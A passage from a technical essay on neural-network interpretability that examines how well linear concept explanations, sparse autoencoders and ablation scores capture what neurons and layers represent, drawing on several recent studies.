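The weight on $y$ is also ½, and a constant of −¼ makes the average prediction correct. The best weighted sum is therefore ½$x$ + ½$y$ − ¼.

A second neuron outputs 1 when exactly one of the properties is present. It is active on half the inputs, and its covariance with $x$ is ¼ − ½ × ½ = 0. Both weights are then 0, and the best prediction is always ½.

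| $x$ | $y$ | "Both" neuron | Prediction | "Exactly one" neuron | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two properties completely determine the "both" neuron and the "exactly one" neuron, but a weighted sum of the properties leaves error in each. For the "both" neuron, every prediction is off by 1/4. The squared error is 1/16, a third of the variance, so the weighted sum explains two thirds. For the "exactly one" neuron, the squared error is 1/4, equal to the variance, so the weighted sum explains none of it.

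These shares depend on how common the properties are. If each is present in a fraction $p$ of the inputs, a weighted sum explains $2p/(1+p)$ of the variance of the "both" neuron. At $p = 0.1$ this is 18%, while the share for the "exactly one" neuron rises to 78%, because the two properties rarely occur together. Most concepts in a real concept set are rarer than that, so a neuron that is active only when two independent concepts are both present could look almost impossible to explain.

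Adding the combined concept $z$, which is 1 when both properties are present, makes both explanations exact, since the first neuron equals $z$ and the second equals $x + y - 2z$. Adding unrelated concepts would not help with either neuron. However, the 8,438 concepts of LE(SigLIP) form about 36 million pairs, far too many to include. The logical labels of Mu and Andreas can express such combinations directly, but Oikarinen and Weng prefer weighted sums because these preserve the strength of the activation and are much faster to search.

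### Neurons that respond to what is missing

A neuron may also depend on a concept by being less active when the concept is present. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an otherwise unchanged input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can do this with a negative weight on a neuron that detects the concept, plus something that keeps the activation up when the concept is absent, such as another concept or a constant. In their biological example, a model of motion detection in fruit flies, the output neuron responds to movement in one direction only if there is no movement in the opposite direction. This helps the fly tell sideways motion from an approaching predator.

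Hesse and colleagues look for the suppressing concepts in the image patches that give a neuron its lowest values, measured before the network replaces negative values with 0. They also use attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image raised or lowered an output. They apply these methods to images of classes other than the one the output stands for, and look for parts that lowered the output. Researchers normally use images of the output's own class, but those rarely contain the concepts that suppress it.

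The experiment compared random patches with suppressing patches on the last layer of three image classifiers. For each neuron, a small patch was pasted into a random corner of each of the 100 pictures that activated it most. In ResNet-50, random patches lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, and suppressing patches lowered it to 0.03. In VGG-19, random patches lowered it from 2.98 to 2.68, and suppressing patches lowered it to 0.94. The two kinds of patch had significantly different effects for all 512 neurons in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16.

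So nearly every neuron in these layers has something that suppresses it. This is less surprising given that Hesse and colleagues searched for the most suppressive patches they could find, and that a small but consistent effect is enough for significance. The counts don't measure how much of a neuron's variance on ordinary pictures comes from suppression.

The network does seem to use it, particularly to separate similar classes. For example, one ResNet-50 neuron responds to Border collies, and patches showing Leonbergers, another breed, suppress it. Pasting eight suppressing patches into correctly classified pictures changed the network's classification 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of that effect probably comes from the patches showing something else that the network recognises. When Hesse and colleagues allowed only changes that raised no neuron's activation,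 the figures were 8.2% and 3.5%, a much smaller but still real effect.

Explanations that list which concepts are present tend to miss all this. The inputs that activate a neuron most contain very little of whatever suppresses it, so studying those inputs doesn't reveal it. The NOT in Mu and Andreas's logical labels doesn't capture this suppression either. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the excluded concepts, the activation fell hardly more than it did with random patches. In those labels, "NOT water" means only that water and the neuron's active regions do not overlap in the data, which can happen without water having any effect on the neuron.

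Linear explanations use the whole range of activations, but usually after negative values are set to 0. An image that pushes a neuron down to −2 and an image unrelated to it then both give 0, so no regression on the activations can tell them apart.

### What negative weights can repair

If a neuron outputs 1 on pictures without snow and 0 on pictures with snow, the explanation "1 − 1 × snow" is exact. A linear explanation with a constant therefore needs no separate concept for "no snow".

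A negative weight works less well when the neuron needs one concept to be present and another to be absent. Consider a neuron that outputs 1 for boats without people and 0 otherwise, where boats and people each appear independently in 10% of the pictures. "Boat" alone explains 89% of the variance. The best weighted sum, 0.9 × boat − 0.1 × people + 0.01, explains 90%. For a picture with both a boat and people, it predicts 0.81, although the neuron outputs 0. A more negative weight on "people" would increase the overall error, because it would apply to every picture with people, and most of those have no boat, so the neuron's output is already 0.

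A concept that switches the neuron off completely may barely affect the score. Adding "people" raises the correlation from 0.943 to 0.949, too small an increase to meet the 0.02 threshold in Oikarinen and Weng's greedy search. The search is also unlikely to try such a concept, because the published pseudocode ranks candidates by signed weight rather than absolute value, so concepts with a negative weight come after all those with a weight of 0.

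### Would a longer list of concepts remove the error?

If the error came only from missing concepts, a long enough list of concepts would remove it. Researchers can study this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which can be trained with dictionaries of very different sizes. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and looks most closely at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

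For each token, the SAE's error is the layer's real activations minus the rebuilt ones. Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict this error from the real activations, fitting on 150,000 tokens and testing on another 97,000. They call the part that the regression predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

A two-neuron layer shows why separating linear from nonlinear error may be useful. If the SAE rebuilds the first neuron and omits the second, the error is the second neuron's activation, which a linear regression on the layer's activations predicts perfectly. If the SAE rebuilds both but sets every activation below 1 to 0, each neuron's error equals its activation when that activation is below 1 and is zero otherwise, which no linear function matches. Linear error can therefore indicate that something is missing from the dictionary, and nonlinear error can indicate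 mistakes in how the SAE uses the entries it has.

The regression predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. For a dictionary of about 16,000 latents with about 60 active at a time, the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal in size. The size of the error was easier to predict than the error itself, and the regression mostly explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in size.

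Larger dictionaries had less linear error, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the layer's variance when the number of active latents was fixed. Engels and colleagues therefore divide the linear error further, attributing the part that shrinks as the dictionary grows to absent features that a larger SAE could learn. When they extrapolated the trend to even larger dictionaries, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error seemed likely to remain. The larger SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly as the smaller ones did.

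Several checks suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error really differ. New SAEs trained on each part left an FVU of 0.54 for the linear error and 0.59 for the nonlinear error, and the latents from the linear part scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. A better procedure for choosing which latents to activate lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

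The makeup of the nonlinear part is less certain. Engels and colleagues suggest that it is mostly error the SAE introduces when it estimates its latents. To test this, they used an SAE's output as artificial data with known features and added random noise to the reconstruction. Their estimate of the introduced error correlated with the amount of noise at 0.90. But in a second test, with data made from random vectors, the method failed even without noise. The split therefore depends on assumptions about how the model arranges its features, and nobody can check those assumptions directly.

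For anyone hoping to explain a layer by adding ever more concepts, these results are discouraging but not conclusive. The levelling-off is an extrapolation, and in some other layers nonlinear error did fall somewhat with larger dictionaries. Allowing more latents to be active at once also reduced it, at the cost of a longer explanation for each token. (Shares of a whole layer's variance need some care too, since a single direction can account for much of it.)

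*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a later study, suggests that part of the error comes from training SAEs on too broad a range of text. It repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. On such text, these SAEs left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. The general-purpose SAEs had missed linear structure that a dictionary could have represented.

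### Noise, interference or behaviour without a name

Much of the remaining error for a single neuron consists of small activations that the explanation doesn't predict. These activations don't vary from trial to trial, so calling them noise can only mean that they have no useful pattern or that the rest of the network doesn't use them.

The remaining error may also come from superposition. If features share neurons, a neuron that detects one feature also responds slightly to others, which researchers call interference. If 20 other features are active at a strength of 1, and each has an overlap of 0.1 with the neuron, positive or negative at random, the total interference is typically about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45. That is nearly half the response to the neuron's own feature. Interference would be predictable from a complete list of features, but it does not help the network.

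The third possibility is that the small activations are part of what the neuron does, but nobody has named them yet. For example, if someone explains neuron 136 in ResNet-50 as "snow", its weaker responses to dog pictures count as part of the remaining error.

Size alone doesn't distinguish interference from meaningful behaviour. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same problem in work by Olah and colleagues (2025) on the connections between features. For one feature in a small language model, the connections that the network uses overlapped in size with those that come from interference, so no threshold could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe their report as low-confidence.

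Removing the leftover and watching the model's output is more informative, and for SAEs it shows that the leftover matters. Engels and colleagues found that adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the SAE's output restored the model's performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. The survey also reports that Marks and colleagues (2025), who used SAE latents to explain a language model's behaviour, severely disrupted the model when they removed the SAEs' errors from the residual stream.

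Any change to a layer can do some damage, though, so such tests need a fair comparison. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors harmed a model more than random changes of the same size. In follow-up studies, the difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another.

For a single neuron, it also matters whether removing the leftover makes the model better or worse, because interference should be useless or harmful on average and a meaningful response should help. The Top Impact figures for ResNet-50 don't show which, because they count helpful and harmful effects alike. A direct test on neuron 136 would first check on new pictures that dogs raise its activation, and then remove only that rise. If the network became worse at recognising dogs, the response would probably be useful. However, the network could also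 become worse if the rise were interference, because later layers may have learned to cancel the interference they usually receive and would still correct for it after it was removed.

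## Does learning the concepts from the model's own activations solve the problem?

"Skis" could stand in for snow because the human-written list of concepts didn't include "snow". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need such a list. It learns a dictionary from the model's activations, so the dictionary can in principle contain a feature that nobody has thought of or that no word describes. People still have to work out what each latent responds to, but they do this after training, so their vocabulary doesn't limit the dictionary.

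This also changes what a low reconstruction error is worth as evidence, because training an SAE consists largely of lowering that error.

### What the training rewards

Let $x$ be the list of a layer's activations on one input. An SAE first turns $x$ into a longer list $z$ of latent activations:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $f$ sets small and negative values to 0. This part is the encoder. The decoder then rebuilds the layer. Each latent $j$ has its own direction $d_j$, a list with one number per neuron, and the reconstruction is the sum of the active latents' directions plus a constant:

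$$\hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average over many inputs of

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j| .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, summed over the layer's neurons. The other term is a penalty that pushes most latents to 0, much like the penalty on the weights of a linear explanation. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the others to 0. Researchers call the average number of active latents the L0.

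Superposition motivates the method. If each activation is the sum of a few feature directions, a dictionary that can rebuild the activations from a few latents should consist of those directions.

A low error is weaker evidence here than it was for linear explanations, because those used concept scores from outside the network, while an SAE computes its latents from the same activations it has to rebuild. Without a limit on active latents, it could copy the activations by using one latent for each neuron's positive values and another for its negative values. The error would then be 0 on every input, so testing on new text wouldn't reveal the copying. So any evidence the error provides depends on sparsity, and on whether a wrong dictionary could rebuild the activations from equally few latents.

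### Data with known features

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features to check a dictionary against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the size and sparsity of the data. For each true feature, they found the latent with the most similar direction and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

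In one setting, where all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK, the fourth kind, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on how many latents each input can use. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

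The other setting is closer to real text. The most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The spread of frequencies explains much of this. In data built this way, the most common 9% of features account for roughly 60% of the variance, so an SAE can miss most of the features and still explain most of the variance.

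In the setting with equally common features, the SAEs scored well with the wrong directions for a different reason. A dictionary much larger than the layer contains directions that roughly fit almost any activation. In 100 dimensions, one random direction accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length on average, but the best of 3,200 random directions accounts for about 12%, and an SAE can combine twenty directions.

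Korznikov and colleagues made the features independent of one another, which real features are not. They repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a public collection of artificial data with correlated features. The results below are for an L0 of 20.

| Kind of SAE | Variance explained | Average similarity of each feature to its closest latent |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
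| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

On this data, variance explained ranked the four kinds of SAE correctly, which supports using it to compare SAEs of equal sparsity. But it was a poor measure of each dictionary's quality. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 100 explained 0.891 of the variance, almost as much as a TopK SAE with an L0 of 20, but its average similarity was only 0.489.

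### Too few active latents

The SAEs in the first two settings had the right sparsity because the researchers knew how many features were active. With a real model they have to guess that number, and if they guess too low, a wrong dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error than the correct one.

Suppose a layer has two features, $f$ and $g$, each of strength 1 and at right angles to each other. Half the inputs contain both, a quarter only $f$ and a quarter only $g$. An average of 1.5 features are active per input, but the SAE may use only one of its two latents at a time. With the correct dictionary, one latent for each feature, it misses a feature on half the inputs and its average squared error is 0.5. If the latent for $g$ is replaced with one for "$f$ and $g$ together", the SAE exactly reconstructs inputs with both features or with $f$ alone. Its squared error is 0.5 on inputs with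 $g$ alone, so its average error is 0.125, a quarter of the correct dictionary's.

If both latents can be active at once, the correct dictionary has an error of 0. The wrong dictionary's error stays at 0.125, because it would need a negative amount of $f$ to produce $g$ alone, and latents can't be negative.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same thing in larger experiments. They used 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its latents were mixtures of correlated features, but its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary held to the same L0. In a smaller test with five features, they started an SAE at the correct dictionary and set the L0 to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and training moved the SAE away from that dictionary.

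An L0 that was too high also mixed features together, but many latents remained correct, whereas an L0 that was too low affected every latent. A latent also picked up a negative amount of any feature that rarely occurred with its own. Since most topics in language are unrelated, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

The reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem, because the mixtures give a lower error when L0 is fixed too low. Comparing errors across values of L0 doesn't help much either. Allowing more active latents normally lowers the error, so choosing the SAE with the lowest error would just mean choosing the least sparse one.

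Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead measure how large a component activations have along the directions of latents that should be inactive, and look for the L0 at which it is smallest. If a latent's direction matches one feature, most activations should have almost no component along it, because most inputs lack that feature, but if the direction mixes several features, activations have some component along it whenever any of them is present. On the artificial data, this method gave the true L0 of 11. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the measure rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200, and latents were also best at identifying known concepts at around that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

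They don't consider the measure a perfect guide. In one Gemma layer it was nearly flat over a wide range, and an L0 that is too high for some latents may be too low for others. Their artificial data, like that of Korznikov and colleagues, also rests on the assumption that a model's features are directions that add up. If a real model works differently, a correct dictionary of this kind may not exist.

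### Partly random autoencoders and random networks

For real language models, researchers can at least check whether an SAE scores better than one that could not have learned the features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some weights fixed at or near random values. One version fixed the decoder's directions. Another fixed the encoder's directions, so which inputs activated a latent was largely a matter of chance. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

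They compared these with fully trained SAEs on variance explained and on two practical tests. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a known concept, such as the sentiment of a review, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing replaces latents to change one fact without changing others, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

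| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Neither the random decoder nor the soft-frozen decoder came close to trained SAEs on everything. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the results as the baselines matching trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, but the 0.69 is from the random decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Over three layers of two models, fully trained SAEs were significantly ahead in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

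The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with a given feature, so the permitted movement leaves room to learn a great deal. The encoder was also free to learn, so a latent could detect a feature well even if its decoder direction matched the feature poorly. That may be why a language model could describe soft-frozen latents almost as well as fully trained ones (accuracy of 0.88 against 0.90 when predicting which texts activate them). With the random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

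Variance explained separated the trained SAEs from the baselines in all 30 comparisons, more reliably than the practical tests did. It reflects the improvement in the dictionary, as expected, because training optimises it. But few people would have guessed from a variance explained of 79% alone that every direction in the dictionary was still close to a random one. Even the completely random decoder reached 57%.

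In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the randomized models' activations. In many settings, these SAEs scored similarly to SAEs trained on the real models, both on variance explained and on interpretability, although the random models had learned nothing. Scores were usually much lower in a control where the model received new random numbers for a word each time the word appeared.

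The control suggests that the structure comes from the text. A random network's activations still depend on which word it received, and any particular word is rare. If the inputs are sums of a few directions, multiplying them by a random matrix gives sums of a few other directions, which an SAE can find. Its latents may then be real, but they don't reflect anything the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models that the usual scores miss. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In the random models, latents at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few words. The interpretability scores also distinguished trained from random networks better in the smallest models. The paper claims that good average scores are not enough to show that SAEs learn something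 extra from trained models, but it doesn't claim that they learn nothing extra.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

Parts of a layer with a large variance count for more than the rest in an SAE's error, just as the clocks counted for more than the fish in the earlier average. In many language models, a few neurons take enormous values, called massive activations, on a few tokens, often the first one in a text. These values are often nearly the same whatever the text is about, and they can place nearly all of a layer's variance along a single direction, the first principal component.

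Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out what this does to the FVU. Let $w$ be the share of the variance that lies along the main direction. The errors along it and at right angles to it simply add up, so

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} .$$

In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888. The SAEs rebuild the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to 0. They leave 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but the formula multiplies that figure by 0.00112, so the total FVU is about 0.00037 and the variance explained is 99.96%. An SAE that rebuilt only the main direction would still explain 99.89%.

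| Model | Variance along the main direction | Total variance explained | Unexplained share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAEs rank best of these four on total variance explained and the Gemma SAEs rank worst, but the Qwen SAEs rank worst on the rest of the variance.

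Delisle and Tan trained these SAEs themselves, but many published SAEs avoid the problem. They divided the FVU outside the main direction by the total FVU, so a ratio of 1 means no distortion. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for three public collections, including the original Gemma Scope, and 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope it was about 99, but its makers had left out extreme activations in training. When Delisle and Tan also left them out in testing, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

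Much of the difference comes from how the data was prepared. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale each token's activations before encoding them. For the same dictionary, the ratio was 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on the rescaled ones. Reports of an SAE's FVU therefore need to include how the activations were scaled and which inputs the FVU covers.

The main direction also shows how little the error determines the dictionary. Two latents at 60° to the main direction, on opposite sides of it, add up to exactly that direction because their sideways parts cancel. There is such a pair in every plane that contains the main direction, so an SAE can rebuild it equally well in endlessly many ways, much as concept sets with the same span can make the same predictions. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points, about 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most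 to the model's output had no counterpart in another run. (They counted two latents as counterparts if their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7.)

The disagreement extended beyond those 50. In one set of five GPT-2 SAEs, the FVU outside the main direction was about 0.139 and varied by less than 1%, but on average only 46% of one run's latents had a counterpart in another. A small extra penalty on the size of the latents raised the share of the top 50 with a counterpart from 6% to 95%, while the FVU barely changed, from 0.1394 to 0.1387. The error alone gave no reason to prefer one of these dictionaries to another.

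To address this, Delisle and Tan remove the main direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. For Qwen, this reduced the unexplained share of everything outside that direction from 33% to 22%. The top latents now recurred in most runs, but the share of all latents with a counterpart stayed between 44% and 68%.

### How much do the named latents explain?

Even if an SAE has learned a good dictionary, a person understands only the latents that somebody has interpreted. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measured the difference in one small case. The prompts for GPT-2 small were sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the office, Tom gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the activations at the last word, in the layer where the model selects the name.

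All the latents together explained 99.7% of the variance. Munigety then selected fifteen latents that were much more active when a particular name was the correct answer than when the same name was the wrong one. These fifteen explained 30.7%. The twenty most active latents on each prompt explained 95%, but most of these were not among the fifteen selected for their response to a name.

This doesn't show that the other latents have no explanation. Munigety didn't try to interpret them, and some may represent the place, the object or the sentence structure. The 99.7% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the SAE had about 87 active latents per prompt and every prompt was a sentence of the same form, with 16 names, seven places and seven objects. But a report that an SAE explains 99.7% of a layer describes how well the SAE reconstructs the layer, and people may so far understand a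 much smaller part of it.

The two percentages also come from a slightly different formula. For a whole layer, Korznikov and colleagues and Delisle and Tan use the same definition as for a single neuron:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2} .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs, and $\bar x$ is the average of $x$. Munigety instead divides the variance of the error by the variance of the activations:

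$$\text{FVU}_{\text{var}} = \frac{\text{Var}(x-\hat x)}{\text{Var}(x)} .$$

The mean squared error equals the variance of the error plus the square of the average error, and the variance formula leaves out the second term. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 and 12 on two inputs, and the predictions are 7 and 9. Both predictions are too low by 3, so the mean squared error is 9. The activations have a variance of 1, so the standard FVU is 9, far worse than predicting the mean. But the error is the same both times, so its variance is 0 and the variance formula gives a perfect score.

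The variance formula thus ignores any constant offset in the predictions, which is equivalent to adding the best constant to them. The best rescaling used for single neurons both adds the best constant and multiplies the predictions by the best factor. For the same predictions of one neuron, the variance formula therefore gives a value between $1-r^2$ and the standard FVU.

For a complete SAE the two formulas should nearly agree, because training adjusts the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ until the average error is close to 0. Removing most of the latents can make them differ a great deal, because the reconstruction then lacks the removed latents' average contribution on every prompt. The variance formula ignores this constant error, so under the standard formula the fifteen name latents would explain 30.7% or less.

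### The case for sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method. Its defenders can also point out that researchers already use measures other than reconstruction error. SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, tests among other things whether latents detect known concepts, whether they keep different features apart and whether a language model can describe them. According to Delisle and Tan's summary, a lower error at the same sparsity did not reliably improve these results. Researchers therefore have to test directly whether a dictionary is useful.

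The direct tests have problems too. Partly random SAEs did well on probing and editing tests from SAEBench. Delisle and Tan also cite a 2026 study by Chanin, who found that several benchmark scores were noisy or did not reflect whether an SAE had recovered the true features.

Better support comes from experiments in which particular latents predictably change what the model does. Munigety removed name latents one at a time and measured how much higher the model scored the correct name than the wrong one. On prompts where the latent's own name was the answer, this difference fell by 0.67 on average, from almost 4, and on other prompts it hardly changed. The latents were therefore specific to their names, but the model didn't depend on them, since it still chose the right name on 98% of prompts with all fifteen removed.

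Delisle and Tan got a larger effect with grammar. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and copied the activations of five latents from one prompt into the other. In Gemma-2-2B, this switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" in about 65% of cases, and copying a single latent worked almost as well. Copying from a prompt that differed only in some other noun had no effect, and copying randomly chosen latents never switched the verb.

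The same edit never worked in the much smaller Pythia-160M. It also failed at first in Pythia-1.4B, when Delisle and Tan picked the five latents from the 50 whose removal did the most damage to the model. Many of those 50 only helped to rebuild the main direction. After they excluded such latents and picked again from the same SAE, the edit worked in 32% of cases. The SAE's reconstruction error was the same both times, so it could not be used to tell which latents would work.

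## Does predicting a neuron's activations show what it does in the model?

An explanation may predict how active a neuron will be without showing how the neuron affects the model's output, because that effect depends on what the rest of the network does with the activity. Similarly, an SAE's reconstruction error does not show which latents affect the output.

### Why some errors matter more than others

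Let $L_i(v)$ be the network's loss on input $i$ when somebody sets the neuron to $v$ and lets the later layers run as usual. Replacing the real activation $a_i$ with the predicted one $p_i$ changes the loss by

$$L_i(p_i) - L_i(a_i) \approx g_i\,(p_i - a_i), \qquad g_i = \frac{dL_i}{da_i},$$

if the error is small. The slope $g_i$ is the sensitivity of the output to this neuron on this input. An error matters in proportion to its size and to the sensitivity, but the mean squared error contains only the size.

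The model's sensitivity to small changes in a neuron's activation can vary a lot from one input to another. Suppose a later neuron adds up the signals it receives and replaces a negative sum with 0. A small change in our neuron affects the later neuron's output when the sum is positive, but not when the other signals have pushed the sum far below 0. If a classifier gives the right answer a probability close to 1, a small error in our neuron's activation also has little effect on its prediction.

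An explanation can predict a neuron's activations more accurately than another and still change the model's loss more when its predictions replace the activations. For example, suppose two explanations are tested on 1,000 pictures. The first is wrong by 1 on 90 pictures, where each unit of error changes the loss by 0.01. The second is wrong by 1 on 10 pictures, where each unit of error changes the loss by 1. The second has a lower mean squared error (0.01, compared with 0.09), but it changes the loss by 0.01 on average, about eleven times as much as the first, which changes it by 0.0009.

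Sensitivity also seems to differ between layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the activations of one layer of Llama-3-8B at a time with an SAE's reconstruction. This raised the loss by 10.4 bits per token at layer 4 and by 0.9 at layer 30. They then measured how far the altered run had drifted from the normal one after each later block. Errors from layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two blocks, while those from layers 24 to 30 hardly grew. The reconstructions were also better at the late layers, so sensitivity accounts for only part of the difference in loss.

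The early-layer results are so extreme that they need some caution. With the layer-4 reconstruction, the model's loss was 15.7 bits, close to the 17.0 bits of random guessing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept a fixed number of the largest latents in every SAE, including any trained with a different rule, and this may have made some reconstructions worse. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer mattered much less.

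### The ablation score

The ablation score takes sensitivity into account by running the network with the predicted activations. In the version that Oikarinen and Weng use for image classifiers, it is

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i |L_i(p_i) - L_i(a_i)|}{\sum_i |L_i(\bar a) - L_i(a_i)|}.$$

The absolute values stop helpful and harmful changes from cancelling. Before scoring, Oikarinen and Weng replace each prediction $p_i$ with $c\,p_i + d$ and choose the $c$ and $d$ that give the highest score on the validation images. Bills and colleagues, who introduced the score in 2023, compared the model's output probabilities instead of its loss.

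On the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the LE(SigLIP) explanations had an average correlation of 0.377 and an average ablation score of only 0.073. It looks as if the explanations do even worse on what the neuron causes than on when it is active, but most of the drop comes from how the two scores are built. Putting the approximation for small errors into the formula gives

$$\text{ablation score} \approx 1 - \frac{\sum_i |g_i|\,|a_i - p_i|}{\sum_i |g_i|\,|a_i - \bar a|}.$$

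Suppose the sensitivity has nothing to do with how large the errors are or how far the activation is from its mean. The sensitivities then cancel, which leaves a ratio of average absolute errors. If the errors also have a distribution of the same shape as the activations, that ratio is the square root of the FVU. After the best rescaling,

$$\text{ablation score} \approx 1 - \sqrt{\text{FVU}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2} \approx \frac{r^2}{2},$$

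where the last step holds for small correlations. A correlation of 0.377 should therefore give about 0.074.

| Explanation method | Average correlation | Ablation score expected from it | Actual ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LE(SigLIP) | 0.377 | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| LE(Label) | 0.292 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.004 | 0.014 |

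The match for the two linear methods is probably due a little to chance. Correlations vary between neurons, which should raise the average ablation score above the value calculated from the average correlation, as may have happened for the three weaker methods.

Oikarinen and Weng plotted the correlation and ablation scores for explanations from all the methods and found a clear quadratic relationship. They conclude that the correlation predicts the ablation score. This makes correlation useful for ranking explanations, because it takes much less computation and would usually select the same best explanation. The averages also show no sign that errors are concentrated on the inputs where they would do the most damage.

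The same relationship means that an explanation can predict activations well and still miss a substantial part of the neuron's effect. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.8, OpenAI's threshold for a well-explained neuron, corresponds to an ablation score of 0.4. An explanation that left 5% of the variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.05) would score about 0.78, missing 22% of the effect. An ablation score of 0.9 would require an FVU of 0.01.

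It's also unclear whether the relationship holds in earlier layers. The neurons in this test feed directly into the weighted sums that score each class, so no later layers can remove or amplify an error. In an earlier layer, the sensitivities might vary far more, and the correlation might be less reliable. Even in the layer tested, the relationship is a trend across many explanations, and individual neurons can be exceptions.

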